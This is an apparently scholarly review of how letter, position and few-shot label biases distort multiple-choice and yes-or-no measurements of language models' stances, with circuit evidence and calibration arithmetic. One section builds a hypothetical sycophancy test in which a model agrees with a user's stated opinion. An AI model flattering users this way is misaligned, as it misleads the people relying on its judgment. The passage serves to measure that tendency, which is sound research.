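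In Chinchilla 70B, Lieberum and colleagues identified 45 components with a large direct effect on the answer: 32 of the 5,120 attention heads and 13 of the 80 feed-forward layers. They recorded the outputs of all 45 on one question and inserted them into a run on another. The model then mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question.

In the proposed mechanism, some attention heads carry information from the text of the correct option to the end of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads then use this information to find the matching label in the list and raise that letter's score in the output.

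Some other heads attend mostly to one fixed letter whichever answer is correct, and most of the 13 feed-forward parts strongly favour one or two letters when those letters are correct. Lieberum and colleagues do not connect these components with letter preference, but a preference could result if the components' effects do not balance out.

The mechanism is also partly specific to the letters A to D. With random capitals as labels, a simplified version of the correct letter heads' attention patterns recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers, these heads seemed to contribute nothing, and Chinchilla did the task poorly. Replacing the labels to test for letter preference can therefore also weaken binding.

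Wiegreffe and colleagues used two versions of the same question, one with the correct option at A and the other with it at B. They copied the model's state at the last token of the prompt from one version into the other, one layer at a time. In the instruction-tuned Olmo 7B, copying the state after layer 24 (of 32) from the B version into the A version changed the answer from A to B, while copying it after earlier layers did not. A single attention head in layer 24 accounted for the effect.

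Wiegreffe and colleagues also used the labels Q, Z, R and X. In the later layers, the Olmo model first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the correct label only at layer 29. Qwen 2.5 1.5B did the same with unusual labels. With ordinary labels, it showed a fairly strong pull towards A at layer 20, which had largely disappeared by layer 22. In these cases the models favour familiar letters by default, and binding later overrides that preference. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the pull towards A may come from the letter's frequency in the training text.

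More recent work separates the choice of an option from the choice of its letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal state) on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, then shuffled the letters while leaving the option texts in place. Right after the last option, the probes could still identify the position of the winning option but not its new letter. They could identify the letter only near the point where the model had to answer.

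Using patching to change the information that the probes had read at the position right after the last option had almost no effect on the answer, while the same change at the final open bracket controlled it. The early signal therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it in that form. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) also describes heads that select an option by attending to its text, and distinguishes them from the heads that retrieve the letter.

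If the two stages are separate, position preference could enter when the model selects a place in the list, and letter preference when it looks up the label. Wong and colleagues did not test for either bias, but they found that shuffling the letters substantially changed how Qwen3-8B represented the labels, while Llama's representations mainly followed the order of the list. The relative strength of the two preferences may therefore differ between models, which would help explain why Zheng and colleagues ranked the two effects differently from Ovcharov.

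### Why GPT-2 answers A

GPT-2, which lacks binding, tends to choose A regardless of the options' content. In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2024) tested four sizes of GPT-2 only on questions whose correct answer was not A. On ARC Challenge, the models, from smallest to largest, still chose A for 55%, 92%, 98% and 70% of the questions. The preference persisted when the options were random characters or words.

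Li and Gao traced much of the letter preference to a few vectors in the feed-forward parts of the later layers, each of which raises the scores of certain tokens when active. One vector in GPT-2 Medium mainly raises " a", " an", "a" and "an", and one in GPT-2 Large raises " A", "A" and " An". In GPT-2 Small, a vector raises common sentence openings, including " The", " This" and " A". These vectors seem to help the model predict ordinary English prose, and happen to favour an option label when the prompt is a quiz. The last one or two layers counteracted the preference, but too weakly to correct the answer.

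Li and Gao tested the vectors' influence by subtracting the direction for "A" from a vector and adding eight times the direction for the correct letter. With one edited vector, GPT-2 Large answered 96.7% of held-out ARC questions correctly. This shows that a single vector can determine which letter the model outputs. It doesn't show that the model knew the answers, because the formula for the edit appears to supply the correct letter.

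They also edited attention heads, swapping the attention paid to A with the attention paid to the correct letter. In GPT-2 Medium, the swap corrected 91% of held-out answers on a simple two-name task but only 22% on ARC, and it had almost no effect in GPT-2 XL. The feed-forward vectors therefore seem to matter more for this bias.

### Weighing three explanations

Models may prefer some letters because those letters are more common in text, as Khatun and Brown suggested for A. The GPT-2 vectors and the early pull towards A in Qwen support this. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoided D instead of favouring A. This would also fit if D is less common in text, but the test always moved letter and position together, so the models may have been avoiding D's position rather than the letter.

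Letter frequency in the training data does not explain every case. If it did, models trained on the same data would all favour the same letter, but Zheng and colleagues found that they favour different ones. None of the circuit studies compared letter counts with the models' preferences.

Another possible source is unbalanced answer keys. If C was correct more often than A in the exam questions a model was trained on, the model could learn to expect C. This is plausible, especially for newer models that have seen many exams, but there is little direct evidence for it. Li and Gao counted the keys in two common training sets and found that A was correct for 20.8% of the ARC questions, which mostly have four options, and for 19.6% of the five-option CommonsenseQA questions. Those sets would not teach a preference for A, but other quizzes on the web may be keyed differently. A proper test would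 require training similar models on balanced and unbalanced keys.

Missing or weak binding between letters and their answer texts has the best experimental support as the reason letter preference affects answers. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, found that the bias survived ordinary fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions. When they also trained the model to learn the text belonging to each letter, the bias fell significantly. But weak binding cannot explain why a model favours A over C, and the smaller Chinchilla models lacked binding but did not strongly favour any letter.

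The explanations are compatible if the training text gives a model a default letter and binding determines how far the content can override it. Ok and colleagues provide some support for this. The flip rate fell as accuracy rose, but the skew towards particular letters followed an estimate of how likely the model was to produce each letter regardless of content.

The gambling dilemma shows what this means for a stance. Let *c* again be the log-odds for freezing the account that come from content, and ℓ the advantage of the letter A. Let *b* be the strength of binding, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Leaving out position preference, the log-odds for freezing are *bc* − ℓ when freezing is at B and *bc* + ℓ when it is at A. With *c* = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, this gives:

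| Binding | Freezing at B | Freezing at A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| *b* = 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| *b* = 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The content preference is equally strong in all three rows. Averaging over the two orders removes the letter preference but leaves *bc* rather than *c*. An average of zero can therefore mean that the model has no stance or that it cannot express one by letter. Similarly, an average of 0.3 can come from a weak stance or from weak binding.

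A test like the colour task can show whether a base model can bind letters to answer options at all. If the model fails, its letter answers to moral questions are not evidence of a stance. Passing shows less, because the colour task has an obvious answer. After Olmo 7B had mastered that task, its letter scores still differed only slightly on harder tests, even for questions it answered correctly.

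## How few-shot examples tilt the answer

The solved examples in a few-shot prompt show a base model what form an answer takes, but also which answers came up, how often and in what order. If three of four examples end in "A", a model trained to predict text may give "A" a higher probability on the next question, whatever that question is about.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) shows both the benefit and the harm of few-shot examples in an experiment where models named the animal (dog, cat, bird or fish) that fit a description. Without examples, the base model Llama-3.2-1B gave the correct name an average probability of 0.002, but still chose it over the other three names 95% of the time. Eight examples with balanced labels raised the probability to 0.56 but lowered the accuracy to 78%. For the larger Qwen3-8B, they raised the accuracy from 82% to 90%. When all eight examples had the label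 "cat", both models got every description of a dog wrong.

Few-shot examples can show a model the answer format and separately shift which label it favors. In another test, Liu used the labels "very positive" and "very negative". Without examples, three base models almost never began an answer with "very". With examples, the probability of "very" rose to between 0.74 and 0.98, whichever label the examples carried. After "very", the models gave "positive" a probability of 0.80 to 0.86 if every example was "very positive", and 0.05 to 0.17 if every example was "very negative". Researchers add examples to show the format, but they also get the tilt, a shift in the log-odds that comes from the examples' answers rather than the question.

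### Order and frequency in GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues described the bias from few-shot examples in 2021, using GPT-3 to label short film reviews as positive or negative. They drew ten sets of four labelled reviews as examples and tried each set in every order with the 2.7-billion-parameter version of the model. Reordering the same four examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%. With only two examples, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive review came first.

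They then counted how often the model answered "Positive" for each arrangement of example labels, on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative items. When one label was more common among the examples, the model gave that answer far too often, which is majority-label bias. When two positive examples were followed by two negative ones, it strongly favoured "Negative" although the labels were balanced, which is recency bias. The last example could outweigh the majority. After three positive examples and one negative, nearly 90% of the answers were "Negative".

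The same happened when the model could answer with any word. Zhao and colleagues showed it four completed examples, then had it complete factual statements, such as where a person was born. It repeated an answer from the examples 50.2% of the time, although one of those answers was correct only 24.7% of the time. It overused the first example's answer by 8.5 percentage points, the second's by 8.3, the third's by 14.3 and the fourth's by 16.1.

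Adding a single example sometimes lowered accuracy. On the 14-topic DBPedia test, it fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the model repeating the one label it had seen. Even with 16 examples, accuracy varied widely from one set of examples to another. Using a larger model helped only on some tests. The largest GPT-3 model labelled film reviews with 93.6% accuracy after four examples, but on news topics it averaged 61.0%, with a standard deviation of 10.9 points across sets of examples.

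In many cases the model could still tell good reviews from bad ones. For one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a high probability almost regardless of the review. Counting a review as positive only when that probability was above 68%, instead of 50%, would have made the answers 94% accurate. The prompt and the model's own preferences, including common-token bias, had shifted nearly all the scores toward "Positive". Without an answer key to set the threshold, we can't tell whether a 60% share for "acceptable" on a moral question is above or below it.

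### Measuring the tilt with an empty question

Zhao and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the threshold between labels without an answer key. They kept the examples and replaced the review with "N/A", which should favor neither label. With one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 still gave "Positive" 61.8% of the probability on the two labels.

The correction divides each answer's probability by its probability after the empty input, "N/A", and renormalizes. Suppose a real review gets a share of 58% for "Positive" after the same two examples. Dividing 0.58 by 0.618 and 0.42 by 0.382 gives 0.94 and 1.10, so the corrected share is 46% and the answer changes to "Negative". In log-odds, the correction subtracts the 0.48 for "N/A" from the 0.32 for the review. Answer-text scoring similarly divides by the probability after a neutral prompt, but here the examples stay in place, so the division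 also removes their effect.

Zhao and colleagues averaged the model's predictions over three inputs with no content, which were "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string. With four examples, the correction raised the small GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%, and the largest model's accuracy on news topics from 61.0% to 85.9%.

How much the correction helps depends on which input is used as "empty". With one example, accuracy on film reviews was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input, 74.2% with "N/A", 79.3% with a string of random letters, and 79.4% with "the man." On a moral question, choosing among these inputs would be as arbitrary as choosing a neutral prompt.

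Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that "N/A" is not always neutral. When they used it to correct GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, on sentiment tests, the corrected answers leaned towards "positive". Using random English words for the correction worked better.

They also found an effect that neither "N/A" nor random English words can detect. A topic's vocabulary can favour a label even when the words form no sentence. On a test for hate speech in tweets, GPT-J had no preference between "neutral" and "hate" after random English words. After random words taken from the tweets themselves, it gave "hate" a share of 95%. Fei and colleagues call this domain-label bias and measure it by the distance between the two sets of shares:

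$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{y} \left| P(y \mid \text{random English words}) - P(y \mid \text{random words from the test}) \right|$$

If the shares after English words are even, the distance here is 0.45, out of a possible 1. On tests with a large distance, GPT-J rarely did better than random guessing. Adding examples didn't help on three tweet tests, where its average macro-F1 was 56.0 with no examples, 50.8 with eight and 53.7 with sixteen. Dividing by the shares after random words from the test raised these scores to 65.9, 64.2 and 62.7.

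Moral dilemmas often contain words like "steal", "betray" and "addicted". If these words make a model favour "wrong" even in random order, it may condemn both freezing a gambler's account and leaving it open. Like dividing by a neutral prompt, the correction would remove this general lean even if it is part of the model's stance. But because the lean appears when the words are scrambled, this part of the score doesn't depend on who did what to whom.

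Questions that compare two things cause another difficulty. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) point to tests that ask whether one text answers or follows from another. Filling both places with "N/A" produces two identical texts, which the model may treat as a match, so a question meant to be empty has an answer. The yes-or-no version of the gambling dilemma has the same problem, because preferring "N/A" to "N/A" makes no sense and "no" is therefore a reasonable reply.

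Zhou and colleagues instead average the model's scores over a batch of real questions and subtract that average. This works well when the correct labels are roughly balanced. In a survey of values, however, the average may be what the survey is meant to measure, and subtracting it would make a model that favors strict answers look evenly divided.

### The tilt in newer models

Base models since GPT-3 still show the bias, but its size and even its direction vary. *In-Context Fixation* tested six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, from the Pythia, Llama 3.2 and Qwen families, on a simpler choice between "dog" and "cat". With eight balanced examples, they recognized 51 to 86% of the dogs. With eight examples all labeled "cat", they recognized 0 to 12%. Qwen3-8B, the largest, had the biggest drop, from 86% to 0%. It still got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", so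 changing the one remaining label had a large effect.

A single "dog" example could undo the effect if it came last, raising accuracy from 0% to 100%, but the same example in first place changed nothing. Unanimous labels are an extreme case, though. When labels were assigned at random on the test with four animals, the models' accuracy was 46 to 73%.

*Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) measures the effect of milder imbalances on a family of multilingual models. Its developers gave the models four labelled film reviews in every unbalanced combination and calculated how strongly the answers depended on the majority label, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. The 2-billion-parameter base model scored 0.33 and the 7-billion-parameter one scored 0.12, while their instruction-tuned versions scored 0.04 and 0.01. An assistant's resistance to unbalanced examples is therefore a poor guide to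 its base model's resistance. Not all assistants are resistant, either. In *BiasICL* (2025), the rate at which commercial models gave a diagnosis when reading medical images rose almost linearly with that diagnosis's share of the examples.

Recency bias can also reverse. In *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025) added one example at a time to prompts for two Qwen2.5 models and estimated how the overall preference for each label changed. They found that the models shifted away from the label that had just appeared, an "anti-recency" bias that faded as the number of examples rose from 3 to 20. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model favors the most recent label, or correct for the bias by a fixed amount.

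The "N/A" correction was less reliable here than it was for GPT-3. With three examples, it lowered the smaller Qwen model's average accuracy over eight tests from 74.1% to 72.8% and raised the larger model's from 77.4% to 78.2%. For the larger model, the effect ranged from a gain of 12.8 points on one test to a loss of 5.8 on another. When Liu also tried it on Pythia-1B after eight "cat" examples, it brought accuracy back from 0% to 60%, which suggests that the tilt was not just a constant shift measurable with an empty question.

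### How earlier labels reach the answer

Attention heads offer a simple explanation for both biases. When the model reaches the place for its answer, a head compares the current question with each example and takes more information from the examples that match better. Let *s*ᵢ be the match with example *i* and *y*ᵢ its label. Leaving out all other tokens, the share of the head's attention that goes to a label *L* is

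$$\text{attention to } L = \frac{\sum_{i:\, y_i = L} e^{s_i}}{\sum_{i} e^{s_i}}$$

If four examples match equally well and three are positive, "Positive" receives 75% of the attention because it has more terms in the sum. If a head also attends more to recent text, the last example has a higher *s*. Adding 1.5 to *s*, for instance, multiplies that example's weight by about 4.5. If the last example is the negative one, "Negative" then receives 4.5/7.5, or 60%, and beats the majority label, as it did in GPT-3.

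Yu and Ananiadou (2024) proposed this account in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* after studying Llama-7B and GPT-J. They replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", so the models had to learn what the labels meant from the examples. In each model, they identified six attention heads that promoted "foo" and six that promoted "bar". Switching off the six heads for the correct label lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4% on average.

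In a test of the account of majority-label bias, removing one of two "foo" examples lowered the attention on "foo" and raised the attention on "bar". This is weak evidence, because a head's attention always adds up to 1, so removing an example almost automatically leaves more for the rest. In a test for recency bias, moving the "foo" examples from the end of the prompt to the beginning also lowered the attention on "foo". Removing the part of the score that depends on position shrank the difference between the two orders.

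Yu and Ananiadou tested this account more directly by trying to reduce the biases. Strengthening the signal from the rarer label reduced the effect of a missing example on accuracy by 22%, and removing the position term reduced the variation between example orders by 17%. Most of both biases remained, so attention in these 12 heads can be only part of the cause. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that some of the recency bias enters in earlier layers, when the model gathers information from the examples.

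Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. In a few-shot prompt, a label follows each earlier "Answer:", so these heads would promote those labels. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off all the induction heads while models predicted artificial sequences with repeating patterns. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

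The evidence for single heads is more mixed. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), switching off the strongest induction head clearly impaired copying in three small base models but had a weak or insignificant effect in the GPT-2 family. Switching off the feed-forward part of the same layer did about as much damage or more. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes few-shot learning mainly to a different group, function vector heads, which pass on a compressed description of the task instead of copying a token. If so, lopsided examples might distort that description as well as supply a label to copy.

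Liu's experiments examine the bias most directly. He ran Pythia-1B on a description of a dog after eight "cat" examples and replaced the attention output in three of its 16 layers with the output from a run with balanced examples. The average probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 in the balanced run. Replacing the output of only four attention heads produced 88% of this increase. But switching off the heads that most directly promoted "cat" impaired the model when the examples were balanced and did not remove the bias, so the label evidently influences the answer through several pathways.

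He also checked which animal Llama-3.2-1B would have named if its computation had stopped at an earlier layer. After eight "cat" examples, the middle layers favoured the right answer, "dog", in nearly every case, but later layers overrode it, and by layer 14 of 16 no cases favoured "dog". With balanced examples, the share favouring "dog" also fell, to 49%, so one-sided labels were not the only cause. Still, a few-shot score can hide a preference that was present halfway through the model.

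### Four examples before a sycophancy question

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion. A multiple-choice test for it might look like this:

```
Question: I teach history, and I am convinced that homework
does more harm than good. Should schools abolish it?
 (A) Yes
 (B) No
Answer: (
```

"A" is the sycophantic answer here, and a fair test puts it at "B" equally often. Suppose that a researcher places four solved questions of this kind in front. Their answers might all be (A), or they might all agree with the user, or both. To see what each pattern does, assume a model with no tendency of its own to agree. Let four (A) answers add 1.0 to the log-odds for (A), and let four agreeable answers add 0.8 to the log-odds for agreeing. With these invented figures, the log-odds for agreeing with the user (and the share) are:

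| The four examples | Agreeing option at (A) | Agreeing option at (B) | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed letters, half agree | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) | 0 |
| All (A), half agree | 1.0 (73%) | −1.0 (27%) | 0 |
| Mixed letters, all agree | 0.8 (69%) | 0.8 (69%) | 0.8 |
| All (A), all agree | 1.8 (86%) | −0.2 (45%) | 0.8 |

When the answers in the few-shot examples are all (A), the model looks sycophantic in one option order and contrary in the other, and averaging over the two orders removes the effect. When the examples all agree with the user, the model agrees 69% of the time regardless of where the agreeing option appears, which looks like a stable preference for content. Averaging can't reveal this bias, because the examples push the model toward agreement rather than toward a letter. Four examples that contradict the user could likewise hide a real tendency to agree.

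The letter tilt in a real test could differ a lot from the 1.0 assumed here. The nearest evidence is the collapse after eight "cat" examples, but those labels were meaningful words, and the questions had obvious answers. A question about opinions usually gives a model less information about which answer to choose than a description of a dog does, so the examples can influence its answer more.

Four examples are just enough to include each combination once: (A) agreeing, (A) disagreeing, (B) agreeing and (B) disagreeing. Because one of them has to come last, the researcher also needs to vary their order. However, Li and colleagues found that using each letter equally often in the examples may worsen position bias in models with fewer than a trillion parameters. Examples can also change which letter a model prefers, as Zheng and colleagues saw when Llama-30B went from avoiding C to favouring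 it.

### When following the examples is reasonable

One could object that none of this is a bias. A base model is trained to predict text, and the answers so far are evidence about the next one. If four reviews in a row are positive, they may come from a page of favourable reviews, and a model that ignored this would predict less accurately.

Probability theory gives a standard for how far the examples should move the prediction. Suppose that a predictor starts out with no preference between A and B and has a confidence *m* that the two are equally common. After *n* examples, *k* of them A, a standard Bayesian rule gives

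$$P(\text{next is A}) = \frac{k + m}{n + 2m}$$

With *m* = 1, the predictor starts with almost no information about the frequencies, and four As in a row raise the probability of another to 5/6, or 83%. With *m* = 10, its prior favors a well-balanced quiz, and the same four As raise the probability only to 14/24, or 58%. Both results are reasonable given their different priors.

Language models follow such a rule fairly well in a simple case. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave models sequences of flips from a biased coin. The models started with a preference for one side, which caused most of their errors, but updated broadly as the rule requires. *Surprise Calibration* reports a related pattern, in which an example shifts the preference for a label more when the model had given that label a low probability.

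Unlike a coin flip, however, a question has content, so the odds from the examples should be multiplied by the odds from the question. If the content favours B by 20 to 1 and four examples favour A by 5 to 1, B should still lead by 4 to 1. By this standard, a model that answers "cat" for every barking animal after eight "cat" examples looks far too easily swayed. Its behaviour can still be defended on Bayesian grounds, since eight identical answers also support the theory that the answer is always "cat".

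Liu rejects that defence because of a further experiment, in which he gave the examples a mixture of nonsense labels, such as "foo" and "vex", that fit no sensible rule. Four models then put 42 to 67% of their probability on the nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog". He takes this as evidence that the models retrieve labels from a list of those they have seen rather than infer them. But eight nonsense answers are a good reason to expect a ninth, so the result doesn't settle which they are doing.

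The effect of order is harder to defend. The rule uses the number of As but not their positions, so reordering the examples shouldn't change the prediction. GPT-3's drop from 93.4% to 54.3% violates this, as does a single "dog" example that determines the prediction when it comes last but has no effect when it comes first. A predictor could reasonably give recent text some extra weight, because real documents change topic. But letting one example outweigh three would be hard to justify when nothing in the prompt suggests a change.

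When the tilt reflects a sound use of evidence, that evidence is about the document. In the homework test, four agreeable answers suggest that the writer tends to agree with people, so a model that continues in the same way has predicted well. Its answer still isn't a stance, because it would change if the examples did. Running the test once with four agreeable examples and once with four contrary ones, then taking the midpoint, would recover the stance only if both sets shifted the answer equally. If unexpected labels have a larger effect, as Tan and colleagues found, contrary examples will shift a model that predicts agreement further than agreeable ones will, and the midpoint will understate its tendency to agree.

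## Separating a stance from the answer format

Averaging over option orders and taking the midpoint between two opposite sets of few-shot examples both work only if the unwanted influence is equally strong in both directions. With two options, a short calculation shows that a common way of averaging can hide a stance that the model's probabilities contain.

### Stance plus bias

When the first option always has the letter A, a single bias *b* can stand for the letter and position preferences together. Let *s* be the stance, meaning the log-odds for freezing the account that come from content. If the two simply add up, the log-odds for freezing are

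$$L_A = s + b \quad \text{(freezing at A)}, \qquad L_B = s - b \quad \text{(freezing at B)}$$

Half the sum gives the stance and half the difference gives the bias:

$$s = \frac{L_A + L_B}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{L_A - L_B}{2}$$

If symbol binding is weak, *s* is smaller than the model's actual preference.

The formulas use log-odds because a model computes probabilities from scores called logits, one for each token, and the log-odds between two tokens equal the difference between their logits. Anything that raises the logit of "A" by a fixed amount, as certain vectors in GPT-2 seem to do, shifts the log-odds by that amount whatever the options are. The resulting change in probability depends on how high the probability already was.

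Zheng and colleagues make the same assumption in terms of probabilities. In their correction method, PriDe, the observed probability of a letter is the product of a prior for that letter and a belief about the option beside it:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter}) = \frac{1}{Z} \, P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter}) \times P_{\text{belief}}(\text{option at that letter})$$

*Z* makes the results add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so *b* is the logarithm of the ratio between the two priors and *s* is the logarithm of the ratio between the two beliefs. Suppose the prior for A is 98.2% and the belief in freezing is 73.1%. The odds are then about 55 to 1 for A (*b* = 4) and 2.7 to 1 for freezing (*s* = 1). When freezing is at A, the odds multiply to 148 to 1, and freezing gets a probability of 0.993. When freezing is at B, the prior favors the other answer, so the odds of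 freezing are 1 to 20 and its probability is 0.047.

The formula assumes that the order of the options affects neither the belief nor the prior, though the prior may vary by question. Zheng and colleagues use the formula to estimate the prior without an answer key. They rotate the options until each has appeared once at every letter. The content then contributes equally to each letter's average log-probability, so any remaining difference between letters comes from the prior. They do this on as little as 5% of the questions, then divide the letter probabilities on the rest by the estimated prior.

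*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies such a model to language models that judge pairs of texts, and traces it to Davidson and Beaver's 1977 statistical work on paired comparisons. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to test whether models can identify which word in a sentence to stress. Pasternak presents two sentences in both orders, asks which is better, and counts the answer as correct if the log-probabilities of the two right letters add up to more than those of the two wrong ones, which is the same as *s* being positive.

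Pasternak treats yes-or-no questions similarly, asking about each sentence separately and comparing the log-odds of "yes". This comparison cancels any constant preference for "yes" or "no". A researcher could likewise ask separately whether freezing the account is acceptable and whether letting the friend gamble is acceptable. The difference in log-odds would show which action the model rates as more acceptable. It would not show whether the model rates both as acceptable, because the comparison also cancels any general tendency towards lenient answers.

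### How averaging probabilities hides a stance

Many researchers average the probabilities from the two orders instead of the log-odds. The calculations that follow are derived here from the model above, though some of the studies of language-model judges reach matching results. For a stance of *s* = 1, which gives an unbiased model a probability of 0.73 for freezing, the average falls as the bias grows:

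| Bias *b* | Freezing at A | Freezing at B | Average probability | Its log-odds | Average of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.269 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.993 | 0.047 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 1 |

In the last row, averaging the probabilities over both orders removes the preference for A, as intended, but also nearly all of the stance. The preference for A brings each probability close to 0 or 1, where content can hardly change it. A reader who saw only the 0.52 would think the model was undecided, although it favours freezing as strongly as the unbiased model in the first row. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 1 in every row.

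Averaging the probabilities can therefore hide a stance, but under this model it cannot make one appear where none exists. If *s* is zero, the two probabilities are equally far above and below one half, so their average is exactly one half. If *s* is positive, the average is above one half, though possibly only slightly.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, derived the size of the loss for language models that judge which of two responses is better. Let *D* be the probability that a judge picks the first of two equally good responses minus the probability that it picks the second. Near a tie, averaging the probabilities over both orders multiplies the judge's sensitivity to quality by about

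$$1 - D^2, \qquad D = \tanh(b/2)$$

A judge that picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time has a *D* of 0.8 and keeps 36% of its sensitivity. With *b* = 4, it keeps 7%. Liu and colleagues found in an exact calculation over a range of quality differences that the fitted sensitivity fell from 1 to 0.08.

They also checked the formula on real judges by estimating each one's position preference on one set of prompts and its sensitivity on another. Across 15 judges, the logarithms of the observed and predicted losses correlated at 0.99. Both sensitivity estimates assume the additive model, so the match mainly shows that a judge's position preference is stable across sets of prompts. Including position also improved predictions of unseen judgments on all four datasets, lowering the error measure by 14 to 23%, which is better evidence for the model itself. On MT-Bench, one of the four,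 it also changed the top-ranked model from claude-v1 to GPT-4, which human voters had ranked first.

Zheng and colleagues found that their comparison method, which averages probabilities over rotations, made the distribution over the options much flatter. They suggest that the average works like a panel of experts and so produces more moderate answers. The formula may also explain the flattening, because in the additive model a strong letter preference is enough to produce it when probabilities are averaged this way.

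### When researchers count choices

Some studies record only the option with the highest probability. In the additive model, freezing wins in both orders if *s* is greater than the size of the bias, |*b*|, and loses in both if *s* is less than −|*b*|. In between, the letter decides, and freezing wins once and loses once. Over a set of questions, the share of choices for a given kind of option is therefore

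$$\text{share} = \text{fraction with } s > |b| \; + \; \tfrac{1}{2} \, \text{fraction with } |s| < |b|$$

Suppose a model favours the rule-breaking action in 80 of 100 dilemmas (*s* = 1) and the rule-abiding action in the other 20 (*s* = −1). Counting gives 80% for breaking the rule with a bias of 0.5, the same as with no bias, but exactly 50% with a bias of 4. Counting can also exaggerate a stance. If an unbiased model has a stance of 0.1 on every question, it gives the favoured option a probability of only 52.5%, but the count is 100%.

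Order effects can also distort measures of how language models choose between products or texts. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which examines AI shopping agents, warns that a pooled share of one half does not prove indifference, because an agent that always takes the first product also produces it. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B seemed to like its own product descriptions less than other models', choosing them at a rate about 20 percentage points lower. But order decided 72% of the comparisons involving its own descriptions and only 26% of the others, which pulled the rate for its own towards one half. Among comparisons with the same winner in both orders, the rate for its own descriptions was 2 points higher.

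Dropping the comparisons whose result changes with the order of the options is a reasonable check, but it keeps only the cases in which the preference is stronger than the bias. In the example with a bias of 4, no comparisons would remain.

*Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of value systems in language models, defends averaging to one half. It proposes that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by always answering "A", and supports this by reporting that results averaged over both orders fit a consistent scale of preferences much better than results from single orders do. This is good evidence against using a single order, but it doesn't establish indifference, because the model with *s* = 1 and *b* = 4 also answers "A" both times.

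The two explanations predict different patterns in the log-odds. If a model answers "A" because it is indifferent, *s* should be close to zero on those questions and should not vary consistently with their content. If a strong letter preference is hiding a stance, *s* should still vary consistently with content, for example by rising as the friend's expected losses grow. A researcher can test these predictions on a base model whose probabilities are available. A nearly even result after averaging, which opinion surveys of language models often produce, does not by itself favour either explanation.

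### Four components of a yes-or-no answer

Researchers can reverse the order of options, but a yes-or-no answer combines several influences. "Yes" is a word, it usually comes before "no" in the instruction, and it affirms whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these influences using 20 moral dilemmas, ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, and 1.35 million trials. The main results cover 18 of the dilemmas because some models refused to answer two about veterinary care.

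In each dilemma, one action breaks a moral rule for a greater benefit and the other follows the rule. In the gambling case, the basic comparison would be between "Do you approve of freezing the account?" and "Do you oppose freezing the account?" A model with a clear stance answers yes to one and no to the other. If a model answers no to both, it has a bias, but these two answers don't show where the bias comes from.

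Huang therefore also reversed the printed order of "yes" and "no" in the instruction. This splits the usual bias into a part that follows the position and a part that follows the word. In further prompts, the model had to answer with a letter, and A stood for yes in half of them and for no in the other half. Crossing the verb, the meaning of the letters and their printed order gives eight prompts. Huang used these to compute the stance, the letter preference, the position preference and verdict attachment, which is a preference for affirming, or for rejecting, whatever the question proposes, regardless of the answer's letter or position.

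The contrast between two of the models shows why the separation matters. All figures are averages on a scale from −1 to 1. Positive values indicate a pull towards "yes", the first printed answer, the letter A or the affirmative verdict, and for the stance they favour breaking the rule:

| Component | Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking off | GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent yes-no bias | −0.91 | −0.08 |
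| of which word | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| of which position | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Verdict attachment (letters) | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Letter preference (letters) | −0.40 | −0.12 |
| Stance (letters) | 0.03 | −0.28 |

Sonnet 4.5 said no to almost everything, whether the question asked if it approved or opposed. The model favoured the word "no" and the answer printed last, which can be mistaken for a strict moral outlook. When letters replaced the words, it had no detectable preference for rejecting. These results rest on incomplete data, since Huang obtained only 43% of the complete sets of yes-or-no answers planned for this model, and the model's letter results cover only 11 dilemmas.

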